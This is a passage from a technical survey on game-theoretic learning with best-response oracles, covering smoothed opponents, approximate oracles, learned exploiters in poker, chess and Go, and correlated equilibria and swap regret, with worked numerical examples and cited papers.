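Voitovych and colleagues extend the result to smoothed opponents. Their learner doesn't need to know the base distribution, σ or the number of rounds. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, proposed the form of noise they use. The table gives the bounds for classes of VC dimension d, and their sizes when d = 10, σ = 0.01 and there are a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

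| Source | What the learner needs | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haghtalab and colleagues | samples from the base distribution | √(dT/√σ) | 10,000 |
| *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* | samples from the base distribution | √(dT/σ) | 32,000 |
| Voitovych and colleagues | only the history | d√(T/σ) | 100,000 |
| Buzaglo and Hazan | only the history, with independent points (σ = 1) | √(dT) | 3,200 |

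Another way to restrict the opponent is to limit the labels it can choose. *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) reports that an ordinary oracle also achieves the best possible rates if the points are independent and the labels come from a known class of functions.

The learner can also handle an opponent that picks the hardest possible points, provided the learner knows all T points in advance, even without their labels. A class of VC dimension d can label T points in at most about T^d ways, so most of its rules are duplicates on these points. Attias and colleagues find all the possible labelings by adding one point at a time and checking which labels could come next. This takes about T^(d+1) calls to an oracle that returns only whether some rule fits. With 1,000 points, that is about a million calls for d = 1 but 10^12 for d = 3. The learner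 can then run a standard algorithm on the resulting list.

### Poker and other sequential games

In a sequential game, an action is a complete plan for what to do in every situation. Suppose a player is dealt one of 1,000 possible hands and then bets or checks. There are 2^1000 plans, but we can describe any mixed strategy with 2,000 numbers, the probabilities of betting and of checking with each hand. Expected payoffs are linear in these numbers. The possible strategies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners are the plans.

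The follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm reaches an ε-equilibrium in such games with on the order of 1/ε² best-response calls. Chakrabarti, Farina and Kroer (2023) reduce this to the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) in *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles*.

Each player expects the next payoffs to be the same as the last ones, and picks a strategy that does well under those payoffs but stays close to its current one. Because both players change their strategies slowly, the predictions are nearly right, and total regret stays below a constant however long they play. The exploitability of the average strategies after T rounds therefore falls as 1/T instead of 1/√T.

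Chakrabarti and colleagues find the next strategy by solving an optimisation problem over the polytope with away-step Frank–Wolfe. This method keeps a mixture of the polytope's corners. At each step, it either moves weight towards the corner that the best-response oracle returns or takes weight away from a bad corner. The error shrinks by a constant factor over a fixed number of steps, so reaching their target error of 1/t² in round t takes a number of oracle calls that grows only as log t.

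The number of calls also depends on the size of the game. It is proportional to D²/δ², where D is the diameter of the polytope and δ is its facial distance, the smallest distance between a face and the corners not on it. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that δ is at least 1/√m for a polytope like this one with m coordinates. In the card game, m and D² are both 2,000, so D²/δ² can be as large as 4 million. The bound on the number of rounds also grows with D². By these bounds, the better dependence on ε is an advantage only if the target error is small enough to outweigh these factors.

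An unstructured game is also polyhedral, since its mixed strategies form a simplex with one corner for each action. But it has N coordinates, and D²/δ² is of order N. The algorithm also needs the payoff of every coordinate against the opponent's strategy, which is 2,000 numbers in the card game and 2^1000 in the game of texts. So the algorithm does not contradict the √N lower bound.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also prove that the players' current strategies, not just their averages, approach equilibrium. The distance to equilibrium shrinks geometrically down to a limit set by the accuracy of each step. The rate depends on another constant of the game, which is generally hard to calculate. In their experiments on standard benchmark games, even a simpler version without predictions did better than existing methods of this kind, although its theoretical guarantee is worse.

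### Checking the conditions in a game of texts

The number of actions is the easiest condition to check, because the rules of the game determine it. If one player chooses from 1,000 questions and the other writes a free answer, the first argument applies whatever the judge does. The argument still requires 1,000 judgements per round and an oracle that finds a best answer to a weighted mixture of questions.

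Whether the method for sequential games is practical also depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a strategy. A dialogue of ten turns with four options per turn has about a million complete histories, so the description is a manageable size. If a turn allows any 1,000-bit message, that turn alone requires around 2^1000 numbers.

The assumption that payoffs are additive is easier to refute than to confirm. If m features of each text determined the judge's score linearly, any table of scores would have rank at most m, meaning that every row is a combination of the same m rows or fewer. Scoring 200 texts against 200 others takes 40,000 look-ups. If the table has rank 200 after allowing for noise in the scores, at least 200 features are needed. A low rank would support the assumption, but the unusual texts that a strong optimiser might find could still follow a different pattern.

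A separating list is even harder to verify, because it has to work for every pair of texts. The condition fails if even one pair has equal scores against everything on the list but different scores against some other text, and random testing is unlikely to find such a pair. Two paraphrases with equal scores against every possible opponent don't violate the condition, since it doesn't matter which one the player submits.

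Smoothness can sometimes be proved from the way the opponent's texts are generated. Suppose a model draws k texts from its reference policy, its distribution before any selection for this game, and submits the best one. The probability that a given text is among the k samples is at most k times its original probability, so σ is at least 1/k. If the model has since been trained on the game, one can sample texts and compare their old and new probabilities. But σ depends on the largest ratio of new to old probability over all texts, and the sample may not include the text with that ratio.

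## What happens when the best responses are only approximately right?

The guarantees so far assume that the oracle always returns a best response, but a real procedure can fall short in several ways. Its actions may always have payoffs slightly below the highest possible, say within 0.03. It may come only within some factor of the highest payoff, as many approximation algorithms do. It may sometimes return a useless action. Or it may never return actions of a certain class, however high their payoffs.

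Small losses and occasional failures do limited damage. The effect of a constant-factor error depends on how the algorithm uses the oracle. The most serious problem is blindness, where the oracle consistently misses some good responses, because querying the same oracle again can't reveal it.

### A small loss in every answer

Suppose the row player has only M actions and runs Hedge, while the column player's oracle responds to the current mixed strategy pₜ. Its answer jₜ always comes within δ of the best:

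G(pₜ, jₜ) ≥ maxⱼ G(pₜ, j) − δ.

In each round, the column player therefore earns at most δ less than any fixed column would have earned, so its regret over T rounds is at most δT. Adding the two players' average regrets, as before, gives

exploitability ≤ √(ln M / (2T)) + δ.

With 1,000 actions, 346 rounds and δ = 0.03, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.13. The errors don't build up over time, but playing more rounds doesn't remove them.

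Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues prove a similar result for robust optimisation in *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (2014). Robust optimisation is the search for a decision that still works under the worst values of some uncertain parameters. If the oracle meets every constraint to within ε and the regret is also at most ε, the final decision meets every constraint to within 2ε.

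When the oracle responds to the whole history, as in follow the perturbed leader, it matters whether its error is measured on the total or the average payoff. For linear payoffs, Ben-Tal and colleagues show that an oracle within ε of the best total payoff adds at most 2ε to the average regret. An oracle within 0.01 of the best average payoff can be 100 points short on the total after 10,000 rounds, which makes the bound useless.

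### A smooth oracle with slightly wrong probabilities

A smooth oracle should return each action with the probability that Hedge gives it. Suppose its distribution is within τ of Hedge's in total variation, meaning that the probability of any set of actions is off by at most τ.

Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this changes a player's expected payoff by at most τ per round. Hedge's regret bound holds for whatever history arises, so each player's average regret rises by at most τ. When both players use such oracles, the expected exploitability is at most

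√(2 ln N / T) + 2τ.

For 1,000-bit messages, 138,629 rounds and τ = 0.01, this is 0.12 instead of 0.1.

The bound on τ has to hold in every round, so testing the oracle only in the first few rounds can miss a fatal error. In the hill game, where the higher string wins, an oracle that can never return the peak is off by only 2^(−1000) at the start, but by nearly 1 once the history strongly favours the peak.

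### Within a factor of the best

An α-approximation algorithm, with α above 1, returns an action that costs at most α times the lowest possible cost. Such algorithms exist for many problems that are too hard to solve exactly. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, but an efficient algorithm can find one at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

If one player has few actions, the factor carries over neatly. Let the column player run Hedge and the row player use the approximate oracle. Whatever mixed strategy the column player uses, some row costs at most v against it, where v is the value of the game. The oracle's answer therefore costs at most αv in every round. Adding Hedge's average regret shows that the row player's average strategy costs at most

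αv + (average regret)

against any column. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, prove this result, and *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization* (2018) gives a version for maximising payoffs. With v = 0.2 and α = 1.5, the row player pays at most 0.3 plus the regret term.

Chen, Lucier and colleagues also use ordinary neural network training as the oracle, to build a classifier that handles several kinds of image corruption. The classifier did better than their baselines, but they had to assume that training comes within some factor of the optimum, because nobody had proved it.

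An approximation factor also depends on where the scale's zero is. If the optimal cost is 0.1, an answer that costs 0.15 is 50% above the optimum. Adding 0.5 to every cost leaves the strategic problem unchanged, but the same answer now costs 0.65 against an optimum of 0.6, which is only about 8% above it. "Within a factor of 1.5" therefore means little for a judge's score with no natural zero.

If both players have too many actions to run Hedge, each has to query its oracle about the history, and the simple methods fail. *Playing Games with Approximation Algorithms* (Kakade, Kalai and Ligett, 2007) shows this with a short example. Suppose there are 100 actions, and every action has a loss of 1 in each of the first 10,000 rounds. The remaining rounds are divided into 100 blocks of 10,000, and in each block a different action has a loss of 1 per round while the rest have a loss of 0. Any fixed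 action has a total loss of 20,000.

During the block in which action 7 costs 1, its total past cost is at most 20,000, and no action's total is below 10,000. So action 7 is a valid answer for α = 2. If the oracle always returns the action that currently costs 1, the learner incurs a cost of 1 in all 1,010,000 rounds. Adding noise of the usual size, about √T or 1,000 points, doesn't prevent this, because the oracle can still return the same actions if α is 3. An oracle whose answers may have an average cost up to 0.1 above the minimum can also return these actions from the tenth of these blocks on.

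The failure can occur even when the oracle is a standard algorithm that isn't designed to mislead the learner. Kakade and colleagues give a similar example using the greedy algorithm for set cover, where a company must hire subcontractors who can together do every task. With 1,000 subcontractors, the learner using this algorithm pays at least 0.1 per period on average, while one fixed pair costs 0.004. The algorithm's approximation factor would allow only about 8.5 times the pair's cost, or 0.034.

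The scheme with one small player avoids this problem because its oracle responds to the opponent's current strategy, so a bad answer loses the player a bounded amount in that round. When an oracle responds to a long history instead, an answer that looks acceptable against that history can be terrible in the next round, and this can happen in every round.

### Competing with α times the best action

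Kakade and colleagues recover a weaker guarantee when costs are linear in a short description of each action. Their learner competes with α times the cost of the best fixed action. The α-regret is

(average cost) − α × (average cost of the best fixed action),

and their algorithm makes it shrink as 1/√T.

The algorithm represents each action as a vector of d numbers and keeps a current point in the same space. After each round, it moves the point a small step in the direction that would have lowered the cost. An ordinary learner would then project the point back onto the set of feasible mixtures, but that requires exact optimisation over the set.

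The approximate oracle's answer always costs at most as much as the best point in an enlarged set, in which every feasible vector is multiplied by α. The algorithm therefore projects approximately onto this enlarged set by repeatedly querying the oracle and moving its current point a little towards each answer, until the answers no longer improve it. The resulting point may not correspond to any real action, so the algorithm also builds a random mixture of the oracle's answers whose expected cost is never higher than the point's, and plays an action drawn from that mixture.

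This takes up to 4(α + 2)²T oracle calls per round. For α = 2 and T = 10,000 rounds, that is at most 640,000 calls per round, or 6.4 billion in total.

*Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms* (Garber, 2017) replaced the slow projection with a faster one. At each step, the faster projection finds either a mixture of answers close to the point or a plane that separates the point from the enlarged set, which shows how to move closer. *Online Improper Learning with an Approximation Oracle* (Hazan, Hu and colleagues, 2018) then achieved the best regret rate with few oracle calls. The last two columns show the rates at a million rounds, ignoring constants and the number of dimensions.

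| Source | Average α-regret | Calls per round | α-regret, T = 1,000,000 | Calls, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade and colleagues | T^(−1/2) | T | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| Garber, fewer calls | T^(−1/3) | log T | 0.01 | 14 |
| Garber, lower regret | T^(−1/2) | √T log T | 0.001 | 14,000 |
| Hazan and colleagues | T^(−1/2) | log T | 0.001 | 14 |

These methods don't escape the √N lower bound, because they depend on linear costs, as Hazan and colleagues point out.

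Kakade and colleagues left the case of non-linear costs open. *Tilted Convexity and an Exact Offline-Online Separation* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for one class of these costs. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Monotone Stochastic Optimization under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) extends the use of approximate oracles to another group of problems, but it requires a monotonicity condition that the approximation guarantee doesn't imply.

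Kakade et al. and Garber also assume that the losses are fixed in advance, so their theorems don't directly cover two learners who react to each other. Even if they did, the approximation factors would multiply. If both players had low α-regret, the bound on the loss of the row player's average strategy would be about α²v, which is 0.45 for v = 0.2 and α = 1.5.

### Answers that are sometimes useless

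Suppose the column player's oracle returns a best response 70% of the time and a worthless action otherwise. In the scheme with one small player, the worthless actions add at most 0.3 to the expected exploitability, because each earns at most 1 less than a best response.

The solver can do much better by sending the same query several times, looking up how each answer does against the row player's mixed strategy, and keeping the best one. If the failures are independent, all k answers are bad with probability 0.3^k. With nine calls per round, the chance of a bad round in 346 rounds is below 1%. This takes 3,114 oracle calls and, if the row player has 1,000 actions, about 3.1 million look-ups.

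Calling the oracle repeatedly and keeping the highest-scoring answer works only if each call has a reasonable chance of producing a good answer. A deterministic oracle that fails on a query will fail on it every time, and an oracle that finds the best response with probability 2^(−900) has practically no chance of finding it in any feasible number of calls. The solver also needs reliable payoffs, because if a judge's scores are noisy, the highest-scoring answer may have come out on top by luck.

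A smooth oracle is supposed to return weaker actions some of the time, so its failures shouldn't be repaired by selecting the best of several answers. That would remove the randomness that makes the oracle useful. If a smooth oracle fails with probability f and is left unrepaired, its distribution is off by at most f, so the earlier bound applies with τ = f.

### A missing column

Repeating the query can't help if the oracle never returns the action that matters. The following game is an example, and its entries are again the row player's losses.

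| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| **b** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Suppose the column player's oracle never returns column C but is otherwise perfect. Columns A and B form the two-by-two game from the opening example, so a solver using this oracle finds the same equilibrium. The row player plays a with probability one quarter and b with probability three quarters, the column player mixes A and B equally, and the payoff is 0.5.

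The solver then checks its solution. The oracle returns A or B, which earns 0.5, and the row player's best response also pays 0.5, so the measured exploitability is zero. But C earns 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.75, so the true exploitability is 0.25. The actual equilibrium is b against C, with a payoff of 0.7.

More rounds only bring the solver closer to the wrong answer. It has correctly solved a different game, the one without column C.

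The bound for small additive losses still holds here, with δ = 0.25 at this solution, but we cannot learn δ from the oracle itself. An engineer who knows that an oracle is always within 0.03 of the best has a guarantee, which is much stronger than never having seen it do worse.

### Checking a proposed equilibrium

With an exact oracle, one call per player is enough to check a proposed equilibrium, even if finding it was hard. An approximate oracle can still give a useful certificate if its error has a known bound. If each answer is within δ of the best, the true exploitability lies between the measured value and that value plus 2δ. If each call fails independently with probability f, and the solver makes k calls per player and keeps the best answer for each, the measured value is exact with probability at least 1 − 2f^k.

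Without a known limit on the oracle's error, the measured gain from deviating is only a lower bound on the true gain. Any profitable deviation proves that the strategy pair is not an equilibrium, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is. If a player has few actions, though, payoff look-ups can test all of them and establish whether that player can gain by deviating.

### How much do learned best responses miss?

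In large games, researchers often train a model to approximate the best response. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, fix one player's strategy and train an opponent against it with reinforcement learning and tree search. They call the opponent's result approximate exploitability and describe it as a lower bound on the strategy's true exploitability.

The first tests used games small enough to calculate the true figure. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, the true figure against a player who acts at random is 4.74. A version of the method that stores a separate value for every situation found 4.72, and a version with a neural network found 4.07, or 86% of the true figure.

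They also tried three simple strategies in a large version of Texas hold'em, where the exact figures can be worked out by hand. They compared their results with those of local best response, an older method that uses a short search and a poker-specific rule of thumb.

| Strategy | True exploitability | Learned response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
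| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 (69%) | 2.31 (99%) |
| Random | 8.80 | 8.71 (99%) | 5.69 (65%) |

Local best response assumes that the opponent will keep calling, which is exactly right for the second strategy. But it doesn't plan several steps ahead, which is necessary to beat the random player. The share that each method misses varies too much to correct an estimate by scaling it up. Since each estimate is a valid lower bound, one can instead run several methods and keep the highest figure, which here recovers about 99% or more in every case.

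The chess results show why a failed search for an exploit is not proof that an agent plays perfectly. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. Their exploiter could beat the agent trained for 50,000 steps, but not the agents trained for 100,000 or more. They think it failed because it never won a game against those agents and so had nothing to learn from. Even at full strength, the AlphaZero agent was far from perfect and could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5.

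In Go, the exploiter learned to beat the AlphaZero agent, which won every game against two established Go programs even without search. The exploiter steered it into positions that the agent wrongly evaluated as won. The agent then passed, which ended the game with dead stones still on the board. Human players would remove those stones and count the game as a win for AlphaZero, but the automatic scoring gave the win to the exploiter. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the agent had seen such positions only early in its self-play training.

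Giving the agent more search time made the exploit take significantly longer to find. The effort needed to find an exploit is therefore also informative, though it depends on the exploiter. Learning a response can also take a lot of computation. For Leduc poker, it took 150 seconds, compared with 30 microseconds for an exact calculation. The chess and Go experiments used 68 of Google's AI chips for a day.

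In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2025) use learned responses to find equilibria as well as to measure distance from them. They train a strategy for each player to lower the estimated exploitability while training the responses to raise it. In one version, a neural network maps the current strategies to responses. In the other, each player has an ensemble of ten candidate responses. Both versions converged faster than earlier methods in two-player Kuhn poker, another small poker game. They also converged in Shapley's game, a three-action game that is not zero-sum and in which fictitious play does not converge.

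In some games, one candidate in the ensemble did better than the other nine against every strategy that came up, so the others never received any training. Martin and Sandholm fixed this by training all ten, with more weight on the better ones.

Training a strategy to lower its estimated exploitability also creates a risk that doesn't arise when the estimate is used only for measurement. The estimate can fall because the strategy has become harder to exploit, or because it has moved to a region where the learned responses are poor. Timbers and colleagues freeze the strategy and train a new exploiter from scratch, which helps distinguish the two cases, although the new estimate is again only a lower bound.

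## What can best-response queries find in games that are not zero-sum?

In a game where both players can gain together, low regret leads only to solutions in which the players' actions are correlated. These are weaker than a Nash equilibrium, the kind of equilibrium discussed so far. With 1,000-bit messages, a smooth oracle, which adds random noise to every action's total payoff, finds the weakest kind of correlated solution in about 35,000 rounds. Stronger correlated solutions take far longer, and a close approximation to a Nash equilibrium can take nearly as many queries as the payoff table has cells.

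### Why low regret stops being enough

Give each player a separate payoff table, so that the row player earns A(i, j) and the column player earns B(i, j), both between 0 and 1. In a zero-sum game, the two average regrets add up to the exploitability because the payoffs the players received cancel. In general, the sum of what the players could gain by deviating from their average strategies is

(sum of average regrets) + W_play − W_avg.

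Here W_play is the two players' average combined payoff during play. W_avg is their combined payoff if each draws independently from their own average strategy. The two are equal in a zero-sum game but can differ greatly in other games.

Suppose two teams each choose file format A or B. The row team prefers A, the column team prefers B, and mismatched formats are useless to both.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
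| **A** | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0.5, 1 |

If both teams use A in odd rounds and B in even rounds, each earns 0.75 on average. Neither has any regret, because a team that always used the same format would have averaged at most 0.5. Their average strategies are half A and half B, but if the teams chose independently with these probabilities, they would match only half the time and each earn 0.375 on average. Each team could then raise its average payoff to 0.5 by always using its favourite format, so the average strategies aren't a Nash equilibrium.

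### Two kinds of correlated equilibrium

The alternating pattern is still stable when described as a joint distribution. A coordinator flips a coin and recommends A to both teams or B to both. A team told to play A knows the other team was told the same, so it does best to follow the recommendation.

Robert Aumann introduced this idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Let the coordinator draw a pair (i, j) from a joint distribution. It is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every fixed action k,

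E[A(k, j)] ≤ E[A(i, j)] + ε,

and the same holds for the column player. It is an ε-correlated equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε from any rule φ that replaces each recommended action i with φ(i). So the coarse version considers only players who must decide whether to deviate before they see their recommendation.

The exact versions are equivalent in every two-by-two game. With two actions, committing to A in advance changes a player's action only when the recommendation is B, so it has the same effect as switching from B to A after seeing the recommendation.

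A coarse correlated equilibrium may not be a correlated equilibrium, even in a game with only three actions. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the coordinator picks one of the three actions at random and recommends it to both players. Every round is a tie, worth 1/2. A player who ignored the recommendations and always played the same action would also earn 1/2 on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player told to play rock knows that the opponent will also play rock, and can win with paper. A player who responds to every recommendation this way raises their payoff from 1/2 to 1.

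In this example, the players' separate average strategies are uniform and form a Nash equilibrium, but the joint distribution is not a Nash equilibrium. The remark by Chen and colleagues that all coarse correlated equilibria of zero-sum games are Nash equilibria is therefore true only of the separate average strategies.

### Nash equilibria with many players

Suppose m players have two actions each. A payoff query names one action per player and returns everyone's payoff, so there are 2^m possible queries. Babichenko (2018) proved in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* that, for some small constant ε, even randomised algorithms need exponentially many payoff queries in m to find an ε-well-supported equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every action that a player uses with positive probability has an expected payoff within ε of the best that player could get.

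The proof turns the search for a fixed point of a continuous map f into a game. Roughly, one group of players chooses the coordinates of a point a and tries to match a point b, while the other group chooses b and tries to match f(a). At equilibrium, a, b and f(a) nearly coincide, so a is an approximate fixed point. An earlier construction builds f from a path through the corners of a high-dimensional cube. The fixed point is at the end of the path, and finding it takes exponentially many look-ups.

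The constants are poor. With 3,609 actions per player and ε = 5 × 10^(−8), the bound for m players is 16 × 2^(m/6)/m⁴, or about 2 × 10^39 queries for 1,000 players. With two actions per player, the proof gives an exponent of m/22,170, which starts to matter only with several hundred thousand players.

An ordinary ε-equilibrium lets each player play bad actions with small probability. With many players, these small probabilities can make the overall outcome unpredictable, so the proof fails for constant ε. *Well-Supported vs. Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Cheng and Tang, 2017) replaces each player with a group of about log m players whose majority choice counts. A group's majority almost never picks a bad action, which gives a lower bound of 2^(Ω(m/log m)). Rubinstein later removed the logarithm, so the bound for ordinary ε-equilibria is also 2^(Ω(m)).

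Correlated equilibria are much easier to find here. Babichenko notes that randomised algorithms find approximate ones using a number of payoff queries polynomial in m, although deterministic algorithms still need exponentially many.

### From payoff queries to best responses

For a player with 2^1000 actions, one best-response query can replace an enormous number of payoff queries. Lower bounds on payoff queries therefore don't automatically apply to best-response queries, though lower bounds on communication do.

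Suppose each player knows only their own payoffs. The players can still run any oracle algorithm together. Whenever the algorithm queries a player's best response, that player works it out privately and announces it. Each announcement names just one action, so an algorithm that makes few queries would require little communication.

Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, list the known lower bounds on the communication needed to find an ε-Nash equilibrium for some constant ε. For m players with two actions each, the number of bits is exponential in m. Two players with N actions each need N^(2−o(1)) bits.

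In the worst case, two-player algorithms need nearly N² best-response calls and look-ups, however long their queries are. That is far more than the √N steps that suffice in zero-sum games. A smooth oracle doesn't help, because a player can generate the noise privately too.

Two exact calls are enough to find a crude approximate equilibrium. The algorithm picks any row r, asks for the column player's best response j to r, and then asks for the row player's best response i to j. The column player plays j, and the row player plays r and i with equal probability. The row player plays a best response half the time, and j is a best response to half of the row player's mixture, so neither player can gain more than 1/2 by deviating.

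Fearnley and colleagues reach an error of 1/2 with 2N − 1 look-ups and no other queries. *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries* (Fearnley and Savani, 2013) proves that deterministic algorithms need on the order of N² look-ups to get below 1/2, even in zero-sum games. Randomised algorithms do better in zero-sum games, reaching an error of ε with about N log N/ε⁴ look-ups.

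Best-response queries can also find close approximations if one player has very few actions. If the row player has two actions, each column's expected payoff is linear in the probability of the first row, so each column is a best response on a single interval of probabilities. A binary search finds where the intervals meet. *Learning Convex Partitions and Computing Game-theoretic Equilibria from Best Response Queries* (2018) extends this method to any constant number of rows, where the intervals become convex regions. The extended method uses polynomially many queries.

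### An oracle for swaps

Finding a coarse correlated equilibrium requires only low external regret, the kind of regret used so far. If both players follow the perturbed leader with a smooth oracle, each player's expected average regret is at most √(ln N/(2T)). For 1,000-bit messages, this bound falls to 0.1 after 34,658 rounds. The solution is the list of pairs played, with each pair kept together. If no text appears twice in that list, a player who sees their own text can identify the opponent's and reply to it, so the list may be far from a correlated equilibrium.

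Chen and colleagues aim for correlated equilibrium by minimising internal regret, the most a player could have gained by replacing one action i with another action k throughout:

max over i and k of Σₜ xₜ(i)[A(k, jₜ) − A(i, jₜ)].

Here xₜ(i) is the player's probability of playing i in round t, and jₜ is the opponent's action.

Their algorithm treats each of the N² possible swaps as an action in a second learning problem. The payoff of a swap in a round is what the player would have earned by applying it to that round's strategy. Each round has three steps:

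1. The player calls a smooth oracle S times. The oracle adds noise to the total payoff of every swap and returns the best one, based on both players' histories.
2. The player averages the S answers, which gives a mixture of at most S swaps.
3. The player finds a mixed strategy that this mixture leaves unchanged, and plays it.

If the algorithm has low regret over swaps, no single swap would have done much better than the mixtures of swaps it chose. Each mixture leaves the player's strategy unchanged, so no single swap would have done much better than the player's actual play either.

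Sampling S swaps keeps the fixed-point computation small. The exact noisy average can put weight on all 2^2000 swaps, but the S sampled swaps involve at most 2S actions, so a linear program with at most 2S variables finds the strategy.

Chen and colleagues state an internal regret of order √(T ln N) with S = T log(T/δ) calls per round, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. With constants set to 1, reaching an average internal regret of 0.1 takes about 69,000 rounds, each requiring about 1.1 million calls at δ = 0.01.

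The proof of the sampling step has a gap. It applies Hoeffding's inequality as if the strategy xₜ were independent of the sampled swaps, although the algorithm computes xₜ from them. If the opponent moves without seeing the sample, requiring the sample to be accurate for all N starting actions at once repairs the proof. This adds ln N to the logarithm and raises the number of calls in the example to about 49 million per round. The total is still polynomial in n, the length of a message.

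### How little internal regret guarantees

A player with 2^1000 actions can get almost zero internal regret without an oracle. Peng and Rubinstein point out that a player who chooses uniformly at random among N actions for T rounds has internal regret of at most T/N, because internal regret measures the gain from replacing one action with another, and each action is played with probability only 1/N. For a million rounds of 1,000-bit messages, this bound is less than 10^(−295).

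Suppose a judge gives a payoff of 1 to readable texts and 0 to gibberish. A player who submits random strings earns almost nothing, because almost all of them are gibberish. Its external regret over T rounds is nearly T, since any fixed readable text would have earned 1 every round. But replacing one particular string of gibberish with a readable text would barely change the player's total payoff.

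External regret can be up to N times internal regret, so low internal regret doesn't guarantee even a coarse correlated equilibrium here. Internal regret is the stricter measure only when N is small or the regret is extremely close to zero.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm may itself play this way. Its linear program requires the weights of the actions in sampled swaps to add up to at most 1. Setting them all to zero solves the program exactly, and the algorithm then spreads its probability evenly over all the other texts. Requiring the weights to add up to exactly 1 would exclude this solution, but the regret bound would still cover only one swap at a time.

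The measure that matches approximate correlated equilibrium is swap regret, which lets a player replace every action at once:

Σᵢ maxₖ Σₜ xₜ(i)[A(k, jₜ) − A(i, jₜ)].

In the rock-paper-scissors example, average internal regret is 1/6 and average swap regret is 1/2. With N actions, swap regret can be N times as large as internal regret.

### Reducing swap regret to external regret

Until 2023, known methods for low swap regret needed about N log N/ε² rounds, or about 10^306 for 1,000-bit messages and ε = 0.1. Peng and Rubinstein reduced this to (log N/ε)^(O(1/ε)). In *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023), Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues independently found nearly the same algorithm, which they call TreeSwap, and showed that it works with any learner that has low external regret.

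The algorithm runs several learners at different speeds and plays an equal mixture of their strategies. With two learners and 100 rounds, for example, the slow learner chooses a new strategy every ten rounds, while the fast one updates every round and restarts every ten.

Within a block of ten rounds, the slow learner's strategy is constant, so swapping its actions can earn no more than the best fixed action for that block. The fast learner already earns within ε of that amount. When we add the two learners' possible gains, this amount cancels, leaving at most the difference between choosing the best action in every round and choosing one action for all 100 rounds, plus ε for each learner. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average swap regret of the mixture is at most 1/2 + ε.

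With d learners, the bound becomes 1/d + ε. If the basic learner needs M rounds to reach an external regret of ε, the whole scheme takes M^d rounds. For 1,000-bit messages, the best choice of d and M gives an average swap regret of 0.5 after about 2 trillion rounds and 0.1 after about 10^73 rounds.

A smooth oracle can serve as the basic learner. The players can estimate their payoffs by sampling each other's strategies, and the number of samples needed grows only as a power of log N. The solution must keep the mixed strategies themselves, for example as histories from which the oracle can draw again. If regret counts only the actions drawn, an adaptive opponent can make the learner need about N rounds.

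A learner facing an adversary cannot avoid the exponential dependence on 1/ε unless it plays for about N rounds. Peng and Rubinstein prove that average swap regret after T rounds is at least of order 1/log T when T is well below N. Dagan and colleagues prove a lower bound of order log N/ε² + 2^(Ω(ε^(−1/3))) rounds, unless the learner plays for about N/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors. It remains open whether log N must be raised to a power that grows with 1/ε.

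The adversary in one of Dagan and colleagues' proofs places the actions in a binary tree and moves through the leaves from left to right. In each round, it rewards one action on the path from the root to the current leaf, favouring deeper ones. A learner who plays an action on the path would have done better by playing the one a step further down. Halfway through an action's time on the path, the adversary sometimes replaces it with a twin, so that later rounds can't cancel the regret.

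These are bounds on learning. An algorithm that controls both players might find a correlated equilibrium by another route.

### Which oracle finds which solution

The √N lower bound for algorithms that use an exact best-response oracle also applies to finding either kind of correlated equilibrium in general games, because zero-sum games are a special case of these. In a zero-sum game, the expected payoff of any ε-coarse correlated equilibrium is within ε of the game's value, so finding one is enough to estimate the value.

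An exact oracle still works well if one player has few actions and learns while the other plays best responses, as in Freund and Schapire's scheme. The second player has no swap regret, because no swap could improve on a best response. Peng and Rubinstein use the same arrangement in their communication protocol, but compute the best response against a sample.

The table gives the number of queries needed for ε = 0.1, except in the Nash row, which uses some smaller constant ε. The 700,000 figure ignores constant factors.

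| Solution | Exact oracle, 2^1000 actions each | Smooth oracle, 2^1000 actions each | Exact oracle, one player with 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse correlated | about √N steps | 34,658 rounds | 346 rounds |
| Correlated | at least about √N steps | about 10^73 rounds with TreeSwap | about 700,000 rounds |
| Nash | nearly N² calls | nearly N² calls | polynomially many calls if the 1,000 is a fixed constant |

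More structure can make correlated equilibria easier to find. In sequential games such as poker, Dagan and colleagues' method finds an ε-correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, for any constant ε. When actions are combinations of parts and the learner gets limited feedback, *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) gives the first algorithm whose swap regret and work per round grow only as a power of log N. For convex losses on a one-dimensional set of actions, *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) reduces total swap regret from order T^(2/3) to √T, ignoring logarithms.

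## How do the double oracle method and its descendants perform?

In many experiments, the double oracle method and its descendants find strong strategies in tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games with far too many actions to list. But in the worst case, double oracle has to add a large share of all the actions, even when each player's equilibrium strategy is a single action.

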